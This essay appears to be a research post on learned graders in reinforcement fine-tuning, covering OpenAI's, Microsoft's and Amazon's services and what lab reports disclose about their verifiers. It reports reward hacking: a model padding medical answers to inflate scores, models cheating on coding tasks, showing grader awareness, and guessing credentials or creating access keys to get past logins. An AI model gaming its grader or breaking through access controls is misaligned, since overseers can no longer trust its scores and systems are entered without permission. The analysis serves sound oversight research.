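The grading prompt is also inconsistent. Its criteria give 0 to an explanation that invents details of the policy but 0.5 to one that speculates. The claim that Copernicus encrypts data in transit could count as either, and OpenAI's example gives it 0.5. GPT-4o isn't shown the label, so it can't detect when the label and the explanation contradict each other, as they do in the table's third response.

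### Testing a grader and detecting hacking

Before training, OpenAI recommends collecting answers of varying quality and checking that the grader's scores rank them in the same order as experts do. When the customer finds a case that the grader gets wrong, they revise the grader's prompt and add the case to the test. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* also recommends including examples of great, fair and poor answers in the prompt.

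This test covers only the kinds of answers the customer thought to include. A grader might score three ordinary answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, matching the experts' ranking, and still give 0.95 to an answer that lists every plausible diagnosis.

OpenAI calls the exploitation of such weaknesses "grader hacking". To detect it, the customer compares the grader's scores for the trained model with human experts' scores. If the grader's average rises from 0.60 to 0.85 while the experts' average stays at 0.60, the model has probably learned to exploit the grader without getting better at the task. The comparison works because the experts' scores never serve as rewards, so training does not reward the model for exploiting the experts' mistakes.

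The scores on OpenAI's dashboard can't replace this comparison. OpenAI tracks the average reward on a separate set of validation questions and keeps the three checkpoints where it was highest. The same grader scores these questions, so a trick that works on any question raises the validation reward too, and the three saved checkpoints may be the ones that use the trick most. In the example log, the validation reward came from only 20 responses, so chance could account for a difference of several points between checkpoints. A customer who suspects hacking early can pause the job, which saves the model at that point.

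OpenAI screens each finished model for 13 kinds of harmful content and blocks models that fail, but it describes no automatic check for grader hacking.

Some of OpenAI's other advice matches what developers did with their own models. OpenAI tells customers to choose tasks on which experts agree and the model sometimes succeeds, and to rewrite multiple-choice questions so that the model can't score well by guessing. It also recommends a score that rises gradually as answers improve, because the model can learn from it which changes helped. However, partial credit caused problems in OpenAI's own tutorial.

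### A grader that rewarded padding

OpenAI's May 2025 tutorial, *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trains o4-mini on medical questions. Each question describes a patient, and the model must reply with a single phrase, such as the name of a disease or drug. OpenAI used 100 questions for training and another 100 for testing.

The first grader compared strings, giving 85% of the weight to overlap in wording and 15% to an exact match. It gave "gallstone ileus" 0.82 when the reference was "gall stone ileus", but it also gave "hypopituitarism" 0.48 when the reference was "pituitary adenoma", a different condition. The reward stagnated during training.

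OpenAI then had GPT-4.1 grade the answers with a points system:

- 0.15 for an exact match
- 0.35 for a clinical synonym
- 0.35 for the same family of disease
- 0.15 for sharing some words with the reference
- −0.10 for a completely unrelated answer

Scores soon rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, because o4-mini had begun padding its answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. When the reference answer was only to continue heparin, a blood thinner, the model also recommended starting a second drug and described how long to overlap the two.

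The points system rewards padding. If the reference is "varicella", the answer "chickenpox" scores 0.70, with 0.35 for being a synonym and 0.35 for the disease family. "Chickenpox (varicella)" scores 0.85 because it also shares a word with the reference. "Varicella" alone scores only 0.65 if the grader doesn't count a term as its own synonym. OpenAI also says the extra words inflate the wording part of the score.

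For the revised grader, OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 stricter instructions and worked examples, drawing on padded answers from the failed run. The revised grader places each answer on one of six levels of clinical similarity, worth 1, 0.85, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 and 0, and computes

score = 0.9 × clinical similarity + 0.1 × wording similarity

The grader subtracts 0.05 if the answer omits an important qualifier such as "acute". An answer that confuses the major and minor forms of beta-thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, counts as the right family but the wrong subtype, and scores 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.83 = 0.488.

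The revised prompt still has mistakes. One of its examples gives "pancreatitis" 0.843 when the reference is "acute pancreatitis", but the prompt's own rule should deduct 0.05 for the missing "acute". Another gives "riboflavin deficiency" 0.825 when the reference is "riboflavin", although a vitamin and a lack of it are very different. A language model also has to calculate the edit distance between two phrases, which a Python grader could do exactly. A medical expert might have caught the riboflavin mistake, but OpenAI used o3 to check the grader, although it tells readers that experts should do this check in real use.

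OpenAI then ran each model three times on the test questions and scored the answers with the revised grader.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini after training | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.724 | 0.719 |
| o4-mini before training | 0.675 | 0.676 | 0.649 | 0.667 |
| o3 | 0.649 | 0.672 | 0.714 | 0.678 |

Training raised o4-mini's average by about 5 points. Its lead over o3 is less certain, since o3's scores varied by more than 6 points between runs. More importantly, as in Tencent's experiment, the same model supplied the training rewards and graded the test.

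Other figures in the tutorial cast some doubt on the gain. OpenAI prints several individual scores for the trained model and attributes them to the revised grader, but they appear to come from the old string grader. The revised grader rounds to three decimal places, whereas the printed scores include 0.5037037, and all of them fit the string grader's formula. OpenAI's chart of score distributions uses the same list of scores. If the chart also shows string scores, the string grader placed 39 of the trained model's 100 answers in the top two of ten score bands, compared with 46 before training. It would then have rated the model slightly worse after training, while the revised grader rated it better.

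OpenAI acknowledges that scores from the string grader didn't improve much, and says this is expected of a grader that rewards wording. That could well be right, since a doctor might prefer an answer that matches the reference in meaning but not in words. But some padding remained. For the reference "acute rheumatic fever", the trained model added the infection that caused it and the type of immune reaction. OpenAI thinks such additions often made answers more complete, though the instructions asked for a single phrase. Scores from doctors, which OpenAI recommends as a comparison for detecting grader hacking, would help settle whether the model had improved.

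Training also increased the average length of o4-mini's reasoning from 424 tokens to 1,820. OpenAI examined one example and found the reasoning more careful. It noticed that o3 and the trained model sometimes scored 0 on the same questions, and suspected that some reference answers were wrong.

### The end of OpenAI's service

OpenAI emailed developers in May 2026 that it was winding down fine-tuning. Active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to the email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI immediately closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI's schedule still listed the January date in mid-November.

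Reinforcement fine-tuning probably ended sooner for most customers. OpenAI's guide lists o4-mini as the only model customers can train this way, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions. By mid-November, o4-mini no longer appeared among the upcoming shutdowns, which suggests it had shut down as planned. youngju.dev (2026) reports that OpenAI had also offered reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 in a private beta, but GPT-5 shuts down on December 11.

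OpenAI is also retiring the grader models. It scheduled o1, o3-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 model to shut down on the same day as o4-mini. o3 follows on December 11, and GPT-4o and the remaining GPT-4.1 models on January 14, 2027. OpenAI also plans to close its evaluation product on November 30. It had recommended that product for inspecting a model's responses and finding where a grader was too lenient or too harsh.

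### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft sells reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through Foundry, its cloud platform for AI. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini and GPT-5 as generally available, but customers need an invitation to train GPT-5. Microsoft announced this arrangement in May 2026 as "gated GA" (general availability). Under its retirement schedule as of June, existing customers can keep training o4-mini until at least April 16, 2027, and Microsoft plans to retire the base GPT-5 model on February 6, 2027.

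Microsoft's graders closely resemble OpenAI's: text comparison, a prompted model, Python code and a formula to combine them. Its documentation names GPT-4o and o3-mini as grader models, and Microsoft added three sizes of GPT-4.1 in April (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft is also testing an "endpoint" grader, which sends each response to a server the customer chooses. This could let customers use a verifier they trained themselves, which OpenAI's list of grader models doesn't include.

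Microsoft is more cautious than OpenAI about model graders. It advises customers to use fixed programs by default because they are faster, cheaper and more reproducible, and to reserve model graders for open-ended answers, partial credit on several qualities, or tool use that depends on context. For these, it suggests experimenting with the smallest GPT-4.1 model and moving to a larger one once the grading criteria are stable. Customers should probably repeat their tests each time they switch graders, since some models are much easier to fool than others.

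Microsoft suggests two ways to spot reward hacking. One is to look for responses that get worse while their scores improve, which resembles OpenAI's comparison with experts. The other is to check whether the training and validation rewards diverge. This can reveal that a model has memorised its training questions, but it would miss a trick that works on every question, because the same grader computes both rewards. Microsoft also warns that a wrong tool call can pass a pattern check, so graders that are fixed programs can be hacked too. The service automatically pauses a job when training and grading costs together reach $5,000, which gives the customer a chance to inspect the responses.

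Amazon offers a similar service in Bedrock, its platform for running AI models. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists three models that customers can train: Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Unlike OpenAI, Amazon names its algorithm, GRPO. Amazon claims accuracy gains of up to 66% on average over the base models, but doesn't report results for model graders and rule-based graders separately.

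AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* describes two options for customers. They can write "custom code" to score responses, which Amazon calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This is a narrower use of "verifiable" than ByteDance's. They can also use a "model as judge", choosing a model hosted on Bedrock and giving it instructions and scoring criteria, which Amazon calls reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Amazon recommends judges for subjective tasks such as instruction following.

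The two options overlap. Amazon converts the customer's judge settings into a Lambda function, a short program that runs on Amazon's servers, and customers' own reward functions can also call models. So a customer could check answers with rules and send only the rejected ones to a judge. That arrangement collapsed in one of Huang and colleagues' experiments. Amazon advises keeping scores "non-exploitable" but doesn't explain there how to test for exploits.

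Amazon also sells reinforcement fine-tuning through SageMaker AI, its platform for building models. In March 2026, AWS extended the service to open models including gpt-oss-120b and several that DeepSeek fine-tuned on examples generated by R1 (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). For its own Nova models, AWS requires training data in OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning format, so a customer leaving OpenAI can reuse much of its data but has to set up the grader again and retest it.

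## What do the reports leave out about their graders?

OpenAI's system cards don't disclose what its models were rewarded for in training, and Anthropic's cards are only slightly more informative. The Chinese laboratories that publish technical reports disclose far more, but their reports usually lack the figures needed to work out how much of a model's reward came from a verifier's mistakes. By contrast, customers who fine-tune a model through OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon know what earns a reward because they set up the grader themselves.

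### What the closed-weight developers say

In the data and training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI writes that its reasoning models learn to reason "through reinforcement learning", which teaches them to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. OpenAI used almost the same words in 2024 for o1, its first reasoning model. The description would fit a model rewarded by a string matcher, by unit tests or by another language model.

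The card gives slightly more detail elsewhere. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's better alignment to "our grading during reinforcement learning", and its discussion of a cybersecurity test says that training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. To detect these, a grader must see what the model did along the way as well as its final answer. A program could search for forbidden commands, but recognising unauthorised actions across many kinds of task usually takes judgement, so a language model probably does some of the grading. It is still unclear what graded Astra's mathematics.

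Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, has a similarly thin training section. It describes the behavior of Anthropic's web crawler in several sentences and the "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" that followed in one. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi found "no meaningful differences" between that version's training section and earlier ones.

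The better clues are in the card's alignment assessment, where Anthropic measures "grader awareness", the model's reasoning about how its work will be scored. Anthropic writes that the grader "may be an LLM grader or not". That wording would be odd if every grader were a program, so it is modest evidence that language models supply some of the rewards. Anthropic also refers to "alignment graders" when it discusses the environments that train the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Those are probably language models too, because a fixed program can't judge harmlessness well.

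The card gives no comparable clue about the graders for mathematics and code. The model twice mentions a "grader" in a mathematics example that Anthropic prints, but these mentions aren't evidence about the real grader. Anthropic was looking for cases where the prompt hadn't described any grading, so the model was guessing.

Google and xAI said a little more in 2025. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 mentions "verifiable rewards and model-based generative rewards", and xAI's model card for Grok 4 lists model grading among its reinforcement learning techniques, alongside human feedback and verifiable rewards. Both companies acknowledged that models supplied some of the reward, but neither phrase specifies what kind of task those models graded. Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 are also now more than a year old.

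European law requires some disclosure about training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), prepared under the EU's AI Act, concerns the "types and quantities of training data". But a developer could complete such a summary without disclosing a verifier's prompt or error rate, since these are not types or quantities of data.

### Published hacking rates, unnamed graders

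Although Anthropic doesn't describe its graders, it publishes unusually detailed figures on how often models misbehaved under them. It had Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, read a sample of episodes from every training step and flag those in which the model being trained looked for answers or hidden tests outside the task's materials. On a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were much more common, and Opus 4.8 flagged them in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent models.

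These figures don't give the grader's error rate. Even a perfect reference-matching verifier would accept a reference answer that the model had found and copied, because the answer is correct. This screen wouldn't flag a model that persuades a language-model judge to accept a wrong answer, since the model hasn't looked outside the task. Anthropic's 0.06% is therefore compatible with almost any false-positive rate.

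The card also describes a serious mistake in the tasks that train the model to operate a computer through its graphical interface. A few of these tasks opened on a login screen but didn't supply a password. Anthropic noticed fairly early in training that the rewards favoured attempts in which the model guessed common credentials such as "admin123" or, in extreme cases, created new access keys to get past the login. When Anthropic tested for this behaviour on tasks without this fault, every production Claude model tried to guess credentials in every attempt, and Mythos 5.1 tried more drastic hacks in about 20% of its attempts.

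Anthropic then audited every environment in this part of the training and found that around half either rewarded hacking or left an easy way to do it. It has temporarily removed those environments from future runs. Its earlier checks had missed the problem because it had tested new environments with older, weaker models and hadn't retested older ones after improving its tests.

This account is frank and useful to other developers, but it doesn't identify what gave the rewards, and the remedy depends on that. If a program checked only the computer's final state, it would have rewarded a successful task however the model got past the login, and the remedy would be to check the steps as well. If a language model read the whole episode and still approved, it would need clearer instructions or retraining.

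### What six open reports disclose

The table compares six open reports item by item, five from 2025 and one, *DeepSeek-V4*, from 2026. The marks refer to each developer's account of its learned verifier. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rewards came from rules, so its marks after the first column refer to the judge that selected training data. For Qwen3, the marks refer to the chat model that compared answers with reference answers on general tasks.

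| Report | Used in reasoning RL? | Base model | Training data | Prompt | Error rate and test set | Share of prompts graded | Renewed in training? | Hacking incidents | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Stated | Stated | Not applicable | Stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not applicable | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Kimi k1.5* | Stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Partly stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
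| *Seed1.5-Thinking* | Stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly stated | Stated | Partly stated | Not stated | Not stated | Partly stated |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Partly stated | Stated | Not applicable | Partly stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Stated | Stated | Partly stated | Stated | Partly stated | Stated | Stated | Partly stated | Not stated |
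| *DeepSeek-V4* | Partly stated | Stated | Partly stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Stated | Not stated | Not stated |

"Partly stated" covers disclosures that vary widely in detail. The Kimi Team lists its verifier's inputs and the format of its verdict, but not the wording of the prompt. It gives the number of training examples but not who or what labelled them. I count the share of prompts as partly stated when a developer names the kind of question the verifier graded but gives no numbers.

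A reported error rate can also cover only some of a system's graders. *Kimi k1.5* includes a diagram of its training system that shows reward models for code, mathematics, school subjects and images, but it gives accuracy figures only for mathematics. Its verifier for image questions may have been more or less accurate than the 98.5% reported for mathematics.

The base model matters because a judge may favour responses from related models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. In training, such leniency would produce false positives, and readers can suspect this only if the developer names the judge. The conflicting results for the same Qwen judge suggest that the prompt matters at least as much as the base model.

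### How much of the reward came from mistakes?

The share of prompts graded is probably the most important missing number, because an error rate can't be interpreted without it. Let w be the share of responses that a learned verifier grades and e its error rate. If rules grade the rest without mistakes, the share of wrong rewards in the whole run is

w × e

The Kimi Team says that its reward model graded free-form answers but not how many, so readers can't work out from its report how many rewards were wrong. At the team's measured error rate of 1.5%, the reward model would give 1,500 wrong rewards in a run of a million responses if it graded 10% of them, and 13,500 if it graded 90%.

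Even w and e together aren't enough if the developer changes how often each question appears. *Kimi k1.5* describes tracking the model's success rate s on each question and sampling questions in proportion to 1 − s, so that training concentrates on the model's weak points. The verifier determines which answers count as successes, so if it rejects every correct answer to a question, s stays at zero and the question keeps the highest sampling weight.

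Suppose the verifier does this on 10 of 1,000 questions, and the model succeeds 80% of the time on each of the others. The 10 faulty questions have a combined weight of 10 and the other 990 a combined weight of 198, so the faulty questions make up 4.8% of the samples but 1% of the dataset. Once the model succeeds 95% of the time on the others, the faulty ones make up 16.8% of the samples. As the model improves, a larger share of its training goes to questions on which the verifier fails. Moonshot AI may well have removed such questions by hand, but its report doesn't describe a check for them at this stage.

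The verdict also affects the Kimi Team's length reward, which it adds to the reward for correctness after an initial phase of training. For each response, the team calculates

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

In *Kimi k1.5*, the length reward is λ for an accepted response and the lower of λ and zero for a rejected one. If the verifier wrongly rejects a correct response that is the shortest in its group, the response loses both the main reward and a length bonus of 0.5. The report doesn't give the weight of the length reward, so the total reward lost is unknown.

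*DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1's last round of reinforcement learning used general prompts and preference rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. If every step had the same number of responses, the preference models scored at most 24% of the responses in that round. The actual share was probably lower, because reasoning problems likely continued during those 400 steps. DeepSeek disclosed this schedule in one sentence, but Moonshot AI and ByteDance give no comparable information about their verifiers.

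The number of reasoning problems is harder to reconcile. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, or 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 questions. But DeepSeek's list of reasoning data for reinforcement learning adds up to 80,000, or 88,000 with the extra bug fixes. The two figures may describe different runs, perhaps R1-Zero and R1. Rules graded all of these problems, so the discrepancy has no bearing on a learned verifier, but it shows how hard it is to reconstruct what a checker graded, even from one of the most detailed reports available.

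None of the six reports gives separate false-positive and false-negative rates for its verifier, so readers can't work out how many wrong answers earned a reward, even from w × e.

### The nearly empty columns

Ten of the twelve cells in the columns for hacking incidents and computing cost are marked "not stated", and the other two are only partly filled.

A blank under hacking could mean that the model never exploited the verifier, that nobody looked, or that the developer looked and didn't publish the result. The second possibility is plausible because Anthropic had already tested its environments for hacks, yet it discovered the login-screen hack only through manual review after training had begun. Anthropic has since found that weaker models can detect more of the hacks that stronger models would use if they work on the problem for much longer, so a developer that briefly tested its verifier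 with an old model and found nothing wrong would have learned little.

Some open developers, such as the GLM-V Team and MiniMax, report such incidents. Their accounts are useful partly because they show which precautions failed. Some developers who reported no incidents probably had them too.

Three of the reports also don't say whether the developer updated its verifier during training. A fixed verifier gives the model time to find a weakness, while an updated one may end up more or less accurate than the published figure. For example, if Moonshot AI measured 98.5% accuracy on an early version and then retrained the verifier several times, that figure describes a verifier that graded only part of the run.

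The reports don't disclose how much compute their graders use, which would help readers judge whether another laboratory had enough to use the same method. R1-Zero's training involved 10,400 steps of 512 responses, or about 5.3 million responses. If a learned verifier had graded all of them and written 500 tokens for each, it would have generated about 2.7 billion tokens. Whether that is a lot of compute depends on the size of the verifier and the length of the responses, and developers that use learned verifiers don't report either in enough detail to tell.

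The reports can be very precise about how efficiently other checkers run. *Kimi k1.5* reports that its system for running code starts a container, an isolated environment for a program, in 0.04 seconds instead of 0.12, and can start 120 a second on a 16-core machine instead of 27. The report has no such figures for the chain-of-thought verifier. This gap need not reflect secrecy, since the team probably considered the container system an engineering achievement worth describing and the resources needed to run the verifier an unremarkable detail.

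DeepSeek gives a full training recipe for a different kind of reward model, the one that scored R1's helpfulness. The team had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order, and averaged the scores. It kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, and made sure that preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall so that the model wouldn't learn to favour longer responses. *DeepSeek-R1* also gives the batch size, learning rate and number of passes through the data, and reports that a separate safety model learned from 106,000 labelled prompts. Moonshot AI and ByteDance publish nothing this complete about the verifiers that checked their models' answers.

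### Silence and denial

A report that doesn't mention a learned verifier leaves open whether the developer used one. The revised *DeepSeek-R1*, however, explicitly says that DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, "whether outcome-based or process-based", and its formula for the last round of reinforcement learning sets the reasoning reward equal to the rule-based reward. Xiaomi similarly wrote that it used only rule-based accuracy rewards for MiMo.

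OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose in their training sections for GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1 whether language models graded all, some or none of the mathematics problems used in training.

How much a reader can infer from a missing mention of a learned verifier depends on how likely the developer would have been to mention one it had used. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a company used a learned verifier for reasoning, then finds no mention of one in its system card. If 98% of companies that used one would leave it out of such a card, the reader's estimate should stay at almost exactly 80%. If the document is instead a technical report with a full section on rewards, and only 10% of companies that used one would leave it out, the estimate should fall to about 29%. These numbers are invented, but system cards resemble the first case and reports like *Kimi k1.5* the second.

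Qwen3 describes rules as "widely used", which doesn't rule out a learned grader for some problems. Rules probably graded most of the problems, but it is unclear how any others were graded.

Anthropic and OpenAI, both closed-weight developers, probably use learned verifiers for some reasoning tasks, although the training sections of their reports don't disclose this. Anthropic's definition of a grader and OpenAI's penalties for cheating suggest that language models supply some rewards, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service shows that its training system could take rewards from one. Learned verifiers are also useful for free-form science questions, which both companies have good reason to train on. There is much less evidence for estimating how many tasks use learned verifiers, and none for estimating the verifiers' accuracy.

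A denial has limits too, since DeepSeek's didn't extend to the judge that selected some of R1's training data.

### Reasons to withhold, and reasons to publish

Developers rarely explain why they leave graders out, but Anthropic has published its general reasons for withholding information. Before releasing the card for Mythos 5.1, it asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions and look for important omissions. In the instructions, Anthropic said it didn't want to publish competitively sensitive information, material that would draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or claims it couldn't yet support with confidence. It also left out details of two observations by outside partners because it needed their approval.

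Competition is a plausible reason for developers to keep quiet about their verifiers. A better verifier lets a developer train on questions that others have to discard, and building one can require hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. A company might therefore withhold its training data or the details of its method. Competition is a weaker reason to withhold an error rate, because a competitor would learn from it how well the verifier worked but not how to build it.

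Publishing a grader could also make it easier to exploit. Developers train new models on text from the public web, so a model might learn the wording of its grader's prompt, or a phrase known to fool it, before reinforcement learning begins. Models already reason about their graders without this information. Anthropic reports that most of the longer coding episodes in Mythos 5.1's training showed grader awareness from the start, and that the rate changed little as training went on. It believes most of the cases it flagged did not lead to gaming the grader. OpenAI found that reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring increased slightly during Astra's training, though the increase varied between datasets.

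The worry is reasonable for prompts and working exploits, though a developer could publish a prompt after replacing it or an exploit after fixing it. Disclosing that a verifier wrongly accepts 0.5% of answers would not help a model exploit it, and neither would disclosing the share of prompts it grades or the compute it uses.

Some developers may not know their graders' error rates, since measuring them properly takes a lot of human checking. A company that hasn't done this could publish only a rough figure or none, and Anthropic's reluctance to make unsupported claims would favour none. Even then, saying that it hasn't measured the rate would be informative.

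The strongest reason to publish details of the training grader is that readers need them to interpret the report's other results. Claude Mythos 5 acted as the judge in Anthropic's main behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says that, except where marked, its alignment evaluations don't share tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs with training. This safeguard is valuable but doesn't cover the choice of judge. If Mythos 5 had also supplied rewards during training, Mythos 5.1 could have learned to write responses that Mythos 5 scores highly, and the audit would have the same weakness as Tencent's experiment, in which one model both trained and tested another. There is no sign that this happened, and Anthropic could rule it out by naming the models that graded training.

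OpenAI already gives this kind of detail about graders it uses for testing. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to medical questions, longer responses can score higher because they have more chances to meet the grading criteria, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's responses averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. A reward based on a similar list of criteria would also encourage long answers during training, but OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether it used such a reward or corrected it for length.

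Developers could also let outsiders examine their graders in confidence. The outside evaluations in the Astra card deal with the model's behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack targets outside the scope of a simulated cybersecurity exercise, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version. At Anthropic, the evaluation group METR has estimated how much AI is speeding up the company's research and has tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, as thezvi describes. Evaluators can do all of this work without seeing the training rewards.

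To check a learned verifier, an evaluator would need a random sample of the responses the verifier accepted near the end of training, along with the questions and reference answers. Experts could then count the wrong responses. The developer could keep the prompt, the data and the verifier private, and publish only the false-positive rate and the share of training that used the verifier.
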